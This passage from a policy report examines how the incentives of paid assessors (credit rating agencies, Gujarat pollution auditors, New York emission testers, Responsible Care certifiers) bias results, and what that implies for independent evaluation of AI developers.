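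Gal-Or and Ghose also compare three ways of deciding how much firms share and invest. Firms do the least of both when they choose independently, more when an alliance maximises the industry's joint profit, and the most when a planner also counts customers' interests. This gives some support to letting developers run an exchange together, provided they don't also use it to fix prices.

### When certifiers compete

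An evaluation affects safety spending differently. If it lets outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one, developers have more reason to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) shows that a certifier increases a seller's incentive to provide quality, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers could observe it themselves.

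How much a certifier reveals depends on competition. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, finds that in a range of settings a certifier with no competitors does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. For example, suppose AI systems vary evenly in value to buyers from 0 to 10, and a monopoly certifier confirms only that a system is not worthless. Buyers pay 5, the average, for a certified system and nothing for an uncertified one. Every developer will then pay almost 5 for the certificate, and buyers learn practically nothing from it. A developer also gains nothing by improving its system once it has passed.

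Competition between certifiers can end this arrangement. A developer whose system is worth 9 would pay a rival certifier to publish the exact figure. Once the developers of the best systems switch, the average value of the systems with the plain certificate falls, which gives the developers of the next best a reason to switch too. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way. But pass-or-fail certificates are common in practice. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies product safety, typically keeps its exact test results confidential.

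In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. They model credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to default and charge the borrowers they rate. An agency announces its fee, examines the investment and shows the borrower its proposed rating. The borrower pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand how this arrangement can distort ratings, while others take ratings at face value.

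In this model, two agencies are less efficient than one under a wide range of conditions. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the borrower another chance at a good rating. When Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depends on its own conduct, one agency always does better than two.

Developers can shop for a favourable result even when evaluators are honest. Suppose two evaluators each judge a model correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. An unsafe model passes a single evaluation 20 per cent of the time. If the developer can try both evaluators and publish only the result it prefers, an unsafe model gets at least one pass 36 per cent of the time. If the developer must publish both results, an unsafe model gets two passes only 4 per cent of the time. Adding a second evaluator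 can therefore leave the public much better informed or somewhat worse informed, depending on who decides what to publish.

How readers interpret published results also matters. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common and a developer publishes one pass. A reader who knows that the developer consulted both evaluators will infer that the other result was a fail. The two results cancel out, which leaves a 50 per cent chance that the model is safe. A reader who takes the pass at face value would put the chance at 80 per cent.

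Skreta and Veldkamp also assume that the agencies are honest, and use the complexity of the assets to explain why ratings became biased when they did. Agencies mostly agree about a simple asset, so the borrower gains little by shopping around for a rating, but their opinions of complex assets vary more. By the same arithmetic, if evaluators are right 95 per cent of the time, adding a second one raises an unsafe model's chance of at least one pass from 5 to about 10 per cent. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises from 40 to 64 per cent. Tests of AI agents are probably closer to the second case, because repeatable tests are hard to build.

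The main difference between Lizzeri's certifiers and Bolton and colleagues' agencies is that the certifiers commit to a disclosure rule in advance. A certifier that must publish under its own rule can't hide a result to please a client. An agency with no such rule stays honest mainly because it fears damaging its reputation. Bolton and colleagues show that this fear weakens when more investors are trusting or when a client brings in a lot of business. Hart and Moore's efficient outside owner also faced competition, but its customers wanted a better service, whereas a developer may want a more flattering evaluation.

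Bolton and colleagues consider several remedies. If the borrower pays before seeing the rating, the agency no longer gains by inflating it, but the borrower can still withhold a bad rating unless every rating it commissions must be published. Payment in advance also gives the agency less reason to work carefully, so somebody may need to oversee its methods. In AI, removing payment between developer and evaluator would therefore not be enough by itself. SecureBio is a non-profit, but as long as it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, Anthropic has the veto that makes shopping possible.

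### A model of AI companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a large language model and at least two firms build competing products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee and decides how much safety training to add for its own product. Finally, the firms compete by choosing how much to sell. In the main version, only the firms pay for accidents, so the provider's incentive to invest in safety is the higher fee it can get for a safer model.

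The provider's work and the firms' work are substitutes here, much as they are in Gordon and colleagues' simplest case. Each firm has a target level of safety investment and makes up any shortfall left by the provider. If the target is 10, the firm adds 6 when the provider's work is worth 4 to it, and nothing when that work is worth 12. More investment by the provider can reduce the firms' own investment, but it never reduces the total.

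Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little, even from the industry's point of view. Suppose some extra safety work would cost the provider 7 and be worth 1 to each of ten firms. If bargaining gives the provider half of that value, it would collect only 5, so it wouldn't do the work. The firms would gain by covering the cost together, but each one negotiates alone. The provider invests more under a flat subscription than under a usage-based fee.

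Competition generally pushes firms' own investment the other way, above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, because part of what a firm gains from a safer product comes from its rivals' customers. Suppose spending 1 on safety brings a firm 1.5, of which 0.8 comes from rivals. The firm spends the money, although the industry as a whole gains only 0.7, less than the 1 spent.

This result counts against Gal-Or and Ghose's case for joint decisions. In their model, firms that chose investment jointly would invest more, because each firm's work helps the others. In Tsoy's model, each firm keeps the benefits of its own training and takes customers from its rivals, so firms that coordinated would cut that training. A developer consortium might have both effects, paying for more shared tests while giving its members an opportunity to agree that nobody needs to do more than that. That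 would be a reason to let it set minimum spending levels but never maximum ones.

Tsoy also considers minimum safety requirements. These don't reduce investment, but strict ones lower profits and could drive the provider out of the market or discourage firms from using AI. Tsoy contrasts this result with a one-provider, one-firm model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in which weak regulation can backfire.

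The model leaves out much of what matters for shared safety services. It has only one provider, so it doesn't cover a race between companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, except in a brief extension in an appendix. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and focuses on ordinary errors that more training data can reduce. Tsoy also assumes that the regulator's audits work perfectly, so no evaluator can be lenient, mistaken or corrupt. The main welfare measure omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, so it is a poor guide to how much safety the public should want.

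### Two kinds of provider at once

None of these models has a member-owned safety provider and a for-profit one operating side by side. Gupta and Zhdanov compare the two forms of ownership, but each network in their model operates alone. The certification literature may come closer. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim cite several papers on competing certifiers, including one by Fischer and Lyon (2014). In the absence of a model of the combination, the best available approach is to separate the ways in which a second provider could matter. Some of them would operate whoever owned the two providers:

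- A second exchange can split the reports. Developers then tend to spend more to make up for the lessons they miss. The risk can still rise or stay the same, and it falls only if sharing had made them relax too much.
- A second test suite can catch failures that the first one misses, though this lowers risk only if the developer can't hide the result.
- Developers can shop for a favourable evaluation. Being safe then earns them less, so they have less reason to spend on it.
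- Evaluators can compete by disclosing more. A developer that has spent heavily on safety can then prove it, which makes the spending more worthwhile.

Others depend on the two providers having different kinds of owner:

- A commercial auditor can serve developers that a consortium keeps out, and a consortium's tests can limit what the auditor charges. More developers get tested either way, though lower prices might reduce the total bill.
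- A provider that doesn't live on fees from the companies it assesses can serve as a check on one that does. If both test the same model and publish, a lenient result is easier to spot. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a higher expected cost to an agency's reputation makes it less likely to inflate a rating.
- A consortium loses some of its power over members if an expelled developer can simply buy a certificate elsewhere. Members could then ignore its rules on spending at less cost to themselves.
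- The same way out can be useful if the members have agreed to hold spending down. One developer could break ranks, invest more and hire an outside auditor to confirm it.
- Large developers might leave a shared exchange for a commercial service built around their needs. They probably have the most incidents to report, so their departure could leave the exchange too small to be worth running. In the example with two separate safeguards, losing the exchange altogether would double each developer's spending from 4.5 to 9 and raise the risk from 5.5 to 10 per cent.

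## Experiments and natural experiments: auditors paid by those they audit

The certifier models differ on whether assessors stay honest when the companies they assess choose and pay them. Several industries have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured the results. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory hired and paid its auditor, who measured emissions in three seasons and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

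These safeguards achieved little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for some plants. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

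- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that re-checks might happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

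Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still audited under the old rules, without notice, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59 per cent of plants above it. The reported readings clustered just below the limit, where a false reading was less likely to attract attention.

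| Particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not end false reporting, as the table shows. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, and adjusting for the missing audits cuts the estimated reduction to 19 points.

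The new rules lowered the plants' emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audits. For a common measure of organic pollution in water, where one standard deviation was about 203 milligrams per litre, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams, more than the entire legal limit of 30. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 0.4. It is also affected by a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of violations.

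Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants had a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when emissions were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when they exceeded ten times the limit.

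### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much the change of payer mattered, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work well separately. If plants received a subsidy for audits but still chose the auditor, they could choose a lenient one. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody re-checked their work, a plant could secretly pay its auditor.

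In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme. The higher fee alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, while doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements.

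The accuracy bonuses probably helped. When they began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling throughout the first year. But the researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

Re-checks may also help even when the audited party still pays. After the colleges re-checked one of an audit firm's clients near the end of the experiment, that firm reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, which still chose and paid it. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

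### A rating agency that changed who paid

A change at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In 1974, S&P stopped charging the investors who used its ratings and began charging the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, a research summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011).

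Jiang and colleagues compare S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only among bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

This was one switch by one agency, and a higher rating isn't necessarily a worse one, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. But correcting excessive harshness wouldn't obviously explain why S&P raised ratings only where it had more to gain. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found something similar when they compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more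 business at stake.

Charging readers is also a problem because investors can share a rating instead of buying it. White (2002) noted that rating agencies began charging issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread. An AI evaluation that anyone can read online would be even harder to sell to its readers, which is one reason for proposals to pay for AI assessments from a pooled fund.

People who rely on a rating or audit can also want a favorable result. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Many investors have to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn a high yield without holding the extra capital. A hospital that needs a safety certificate before it can use an AI system might welcome a lenient evaluator as much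 as the developer would.

Owners can also bias an evaluator's judgements. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) finds that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investment. If a minority stake could have this effect, an AI evaluator with a developer among its investors would need to be monitored for bias even if somebody else paid its fees.

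The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer fees, despite the possible conflict of interest, produce a stronger and less biased signal than investor fees or government-sponsored ratings. As evidence, it points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage-related markets at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

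This shows that the ratings were in roughly the right order, but they could still have been too high. For example, if the best grade implies one default in 100 and the next implies five, but the actual numbers are 10 and 30, the order is correct but both grades badly understate the risk. The right order may be enough for someone choosing between two AI models, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also needs the rating to reflect the actual level of risk.

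### A third agency and higher ratings

Moody's and S&P long dominated corporate bond ratings. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition (*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011).

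Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P's ratings became worse on all three measures they used as Fitch gained market share. Ratings rose, and a typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for between one in nine and one in five companies, depending on the statistical controls. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded.

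The most worrying change was that ratings became much worse at predicting default as Fitch's share grew. In one of the paper's tests, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a high ("investment grade") rating when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so the evidence of causation is weaker than in the Gujarat experiment. Fitch might have grown fastest where business was booming, or where defaults were hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn find that its growth was not linked to the demand for debt or to several measures of profitability. They also find that ordinary accounting figures predicted default at least as well in the industries where Fitch was strong, which suggests that the companies there had not become harder to judge.

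Becker and Milbourn think competition caused the result by weakening the reward for a good reputation. An agency that expects large future profits has a lot to lose from a scandal, and a new rival reduces those profits. The simplest form of auditor shopping does not explain the result, because a company could not hide a poor rating by refusing to buy it. Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating nearly every publicly issued US corporate bond, whether or not the company paid.

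Making AI developers publish every evaluation may therefore not be enough, because evaluators could still become more lenient to win or keep clients. The earlier example with two evaluators assumed that they would stay honest while competing.

### Car inspections in New York

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emission controls work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers a period when the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Car owners could still choose the garage. A garage had a reason to please them because it could also earn money from repairs and servicing, and failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to return for the next year's test.

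Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after they adjusted for its make, model, age, mileage and area. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, and using a slightly lower estimate, they calculate that each extra competitor leads stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The effect gets smaller with each new competitor but continues up to the sixth.

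Crowded areas might have had healthier cars or more skilful mechanics, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. One way to cheat is to erase a car's fault codes just before the test, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model year 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier with the older ones. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for these older cars. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

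Another comparison used the 442 stations that local governments, universities and utilities ran for their own vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and having more stations nearby did not make them more lenient. With no other stations nearby, they passed comparable vehicles about 4 percentage points less often than stations open to the public did, even though they were testing their owners' vehicles. This slightly favours letting the users of a testing service own it. But the owners were mostly public bodies and utilities, which may have had little to gain from a false pass, whereas an AI developer could gain a product launch.

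The New York case also shows the limits of fixing the fee. A consulting firm that evaluates a developer's AI model might similarly hope to sell that developer other services. Paying the firm from a pool would not remove this incentive unless the firm also had to give up the other work. New auditors may need particular attention, because Bennett and colleagues find that new stations were more likely than established ones to become lenient when they faced competition.

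### What can keep assessors honest

Competition doesn't always have this effect, and Becker and Milbourn cite two cases in which it seems to have helped. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market in which A.M. Best had been the only agency. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition also improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. Many bonds, by contrast, are first rated ten or twenty years before they are due, so a lenient agency can go undiscovered for a long time.

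Reputation can also restrain an assessor paid by its clients. Covitz and Harrison studied Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still small in many industries, and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best when competition is modest. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But that premium had not been enough to make the audits reliable.

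Oversight helps if it is strong enough to change what an assessor expects to gain. New York's motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet pass rates were still higher where competition was stronger. The Gujarat re-checks were more demanding because they repeated a fifth of the actual readings and eventually determined auditors' pay.

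Making a test harder to manipulate may be as useful as punishing people who manipulate it. Bennett and colleagues describe an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, in which researchers reset the fault codes of failing cars. When the rules allowed two incomplete checks, half of these cars then passed. Allowing only one incomplete check halved the opportunity for fraud.

Liability might also discourage leniency, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

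### How far the findings apply to AI

The finding most likely to carry over is that an assessor's incentives affect its results, since it appears in three very different industries and in an experiment where the same firms reported differently under different rules. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, since false reports could fall by 80 per cent in Gujarat partly because the old system was so bad.

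Auditors in Gujarat also had a true value to report. Two teams could measure the same chimney with similar instruments and compare their readings with a legal limit. No comparable instrument measures whether an AI model would deceive its operators, and two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions. An accuracy bonus based on re-checks would then reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever did the re-check, even if both were wrong.

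Some AI evaluations are closer to a pollution reading, in that someone else can check the result. If a developer keeps an exact copy of the model and the test set-up, another team can repeat a fixed set of hacking tasks and see whether it gets about the same score. An auditor's claim that a company restricted access to certain files is also fairly easy to verify. An overall judgement that a company is prepared for future risks is much harder to re-check, so an assessor could most easily be lenient there without being noticed.

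Overseers could avoid part of this problem by creating a true value themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, an overseer could plant a known weakness in a test version of a model and check whether evaluators find and disclose it. This would catch evaluators who look carelessly or conceal what they find, though it could not show whether they would recognise a danger nobody had thought of.

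Leniency would also be harder to detect in AI. Bennett and colleagues could find an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point because they had 28 million tests. The leading AI developers release a handful of major models a year, so even a much larger bias could look like chance. For the same reason, an evaluator would need a long time to build a track record, so reputation is a weaker safeguard than it was for bond ratings.

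Random assignment would also be awkward. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could do the job, while an AI regulator might find only two or three evaluators qualified to test a particular risk. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings an assigned auditor might stay longer than a year.

Long relationships also have risks. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency received better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. The advantage was greater for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. Evaluators embedded in AI companies depend on their hosts for information and cooperation, so it would probably be sensible to give them fixed terms and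 have an outside party choose their successors.

A developer consortium could copy much of the Gujarat package by collecting fees from its members, assigning evaluators at random and paying for re-checks. No single developer could then dismiss an evaluator for reporting bad news. But the plants in Gujarat had no say over the new rules or who carried out the re-checks, while a consortium's members would control both and might all prefer lenient checks.

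## Statistical studies: industry-run programmes and markets with mixed ownership

US chemical companies have run a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, since 1989, and it did not require outside audits for about the first fifteen years. Because US plants must report their toxic emissions, economists could compare members with non-members before and after audits became compulsory. Their results are a useful guide to whether a developer consortium would make its members more careful and whether outside auditors would make the consortium more effective.

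### A programme without penalties

The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By 1990 only 14 per cent of the public thought well of the industry, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. Few people could tell chemical companies apart, so accidents at the worst company hurt all of them.

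All members of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size, so a company could technically comply by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. One of its board members called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled anyone for failing.

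This could have worked even without penalties. Members met often, so they could embarrass laggards and share methods. But membership could also hide carelessness, because a careless company that joined would look much like a careful one.

### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They counted a firm as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to that norm.

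The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than similar firms. King and Lenox allowed for these differences in two ways. They first adjusted for each firm's size, fame, type of business and existing pollution. After these adjustments, members still improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year.

Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. King and Lenox therefore also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any characteristic that stays constant. Members still seemed to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This method relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox describe the evidence for slower improvement as weak, and are more confident that members did not improve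 faster.

They also looked at whether firms began cutting pollution faster once the programme existed. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and their estimates imply that most of the acceleration in cuts came from non-members.

| Increase in the yearly rate of pollution reduction after 1989 | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, adjusted for measured differences | 10.8 points | 1.7 points |
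| Firms, each compared with itself | 11.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Plants, adjusted for measured differences | 13.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Plants, each compared with itself | 19.3 points | 10.7 points |

The gap between members and non-members is statistically significant in every row, including the two that compare firms or plants with themselves. The plant figures are more favourable to the programme because members' plants did speed up, though only about half as much as other plants.

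One possible reason, suggested by King and Lenox, is that Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it. The programme would then have helped the industry as a whole while seeming to fail its members. Another is that members reported their emissions more fully. That would have made them look dirtier than they were at the start, and they would have had fewer easy reductions left.

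### Predicting who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that neither of King and Lenox's methods settles whether the programme reduced pollution. The first method makes the programme look worse than it was if the firms that joined were those that found pollution hardest to reduce, and better if they would have cleaned up anyway. The second relies on too few firms and on production figures that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

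They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure over a New Jersey plant might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. By using only the part of membership that such outside factors predict, researchers can separate the programme's effect from differences between the firms that join and those that don't. For firms with a single plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

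The method fails if a cleaner process that Dow develops for New Jersey then spreads to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume there is little such spread. Their statistical checks were consistent with this assumption but can't prove it.

In an early draft, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the estimated effect of membership on pollution per employee lay between a 2 per cent reduction and a 12 per cent increase, and was not statistically different from zero. In the study published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress.

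The estimate changes too much between versions to be treated as precise. But both versions rule out more than a small average benefit, and King and Lenox, using different methods, found none.

The programme's effect may have varied between plants. In the draft, it did the most harm at plants that had been relatively clean, while the dirtiest plants may have improved a little. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that peer pressure or shared methods might have helped the dirtiest plants, while cleaner ones used membership as a substitute for further effort. A developer consortium could plausibly have the same effect, helping a careless newcomer catch up while letting a careful founder relax.

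### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Responsible Care also had codes on safety at work, and here its early record was better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, as *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) explains. To predict membership, they used the pressure that firms faced from pollution regulators, assuming this would not directly affect accidents. This assumption is open to some doubt, since a plant that replaces old equipment to meet a pollution rule might also become safer.

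*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that earlier research found fewer accidents among members of the industry programme than among non-members. Its own similar analysis, for 1995 to 2010, found no significant benefit. Either the programme had helped mainly in its early years, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

The same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies therefore have more reason to use what they learn from one another about accidents. If that is the explanation, a consortium of AI developers should be better at preventing failures that damage the developers themselves than failures whose harm falls on other people.

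### Adding outside auditors

By the late 1990s the programme had a credibility problem. Members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced voluntary reviews by other member companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

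*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002. In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification. The audits began in 2005, and every member had to pass one by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Independent, accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and some of its plants.

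Vidovic and her co-authors compared 409 plants owned by members with 526 others, before and after the audits began. Certified plants appeared to make larger cuts in pounds of emissions, although the result was only marginally significant, and the difference disappeared when they measured percentage changes.

This probably happened because members' plants emitted more to begin with. If one plant emits 100 tonnes and another emits 50, a 20 per cent cut removes 20 tonnes at the first and 10 at the second, so the larger cut doesn't show greater effort. The draft did contain some signs of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed time to work.

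In the published version, however, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. They studied 821 plants and allowed for firms' choice to join, much as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had done.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents either.

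Serious accidents are rare, however, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. Suppose that, without certification, 400 plants would each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. They would have about 24 accidents in six years. If certification prevented a quarter of them, there would be 18, but chance alone often produces a difference that large. The pollution result is harder to dismiss on grounds of rarity, because plants emit something every year.

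### What the auditors checked

These results don't support the idea that a consortium becomes effective simply by hiring outside auditors. They are also only weak evidence against a stronger arrangement, because Responsible Care's audits did not hold companies to any particular level of emissions. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and whether it could show progress. A company with excellent procedures for managing its pollution could therefore pass the audit while polluting as much as before.

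The auditors in the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured the pollution itself. An AI audit that confirmed only that a developer had a process for approving new models would resemble the chemical industry's audits. One that tested whether the developer's safeguards stop an attack would be closer to Gujarat's.

Control over the auditors may matter too. SRI Quality System Registrar, one of the approved audit firms, writes on its *Responsible Care* page that a board assembled by the association oversees certification and the approval of auditors. The outside auditors therefore need approval from a body that represents the companies they audit. A consortium of AI developers that kept a list of approved evaluators would create the same dependence.

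Before the audits began, King and Lenox had suggested that self-regulation might need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's evaluator, which had a government regulator behind it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. On that view, outside auditors help, but someone still has to act on their findings.

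The association's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, and nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo third-party audits. But emissions fell among both members and non-members in the earlier studies, so figures for members alone can't show that the programme or its audits caused the fall.

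### Does it matter whose certificate it is?

Responsible Care modelled its audits on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which the chemical industry does not own. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 checks management systems rather than emissions, but the evidence on it is more favourable. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), whose studies Vidovic and colleagues single out as the most systematic in a 2013 draft, both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than uncertified ones. King and co-authors (2005), however, found that certification was associated with slightly less improvement.

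The better results for ISO 14001 than for Responsible Care may reflect which plants were certified, not just whether the standard came from outside the industry. Plants generally choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, and a plant that is about to improve has more reason to want it. Responsible Care required every member company to be certified, including reluctant ones. Potoski, Prakash and Toffel tried to allow for this selection, though it is difficult to remove completely.

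Members of Responsible Care can choose between the association's own certificate and one that also covers ISO 14001. Comparing companies that hold each one would be a better test of whether the certificate matters, because they all belong to the same industry and association. But the companies would still have chosen their own certificates, and one whose customers care about pollution might prefer the certificate that covers ISO 14001 because it is better known.

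### Non-profit and for-profit rivals

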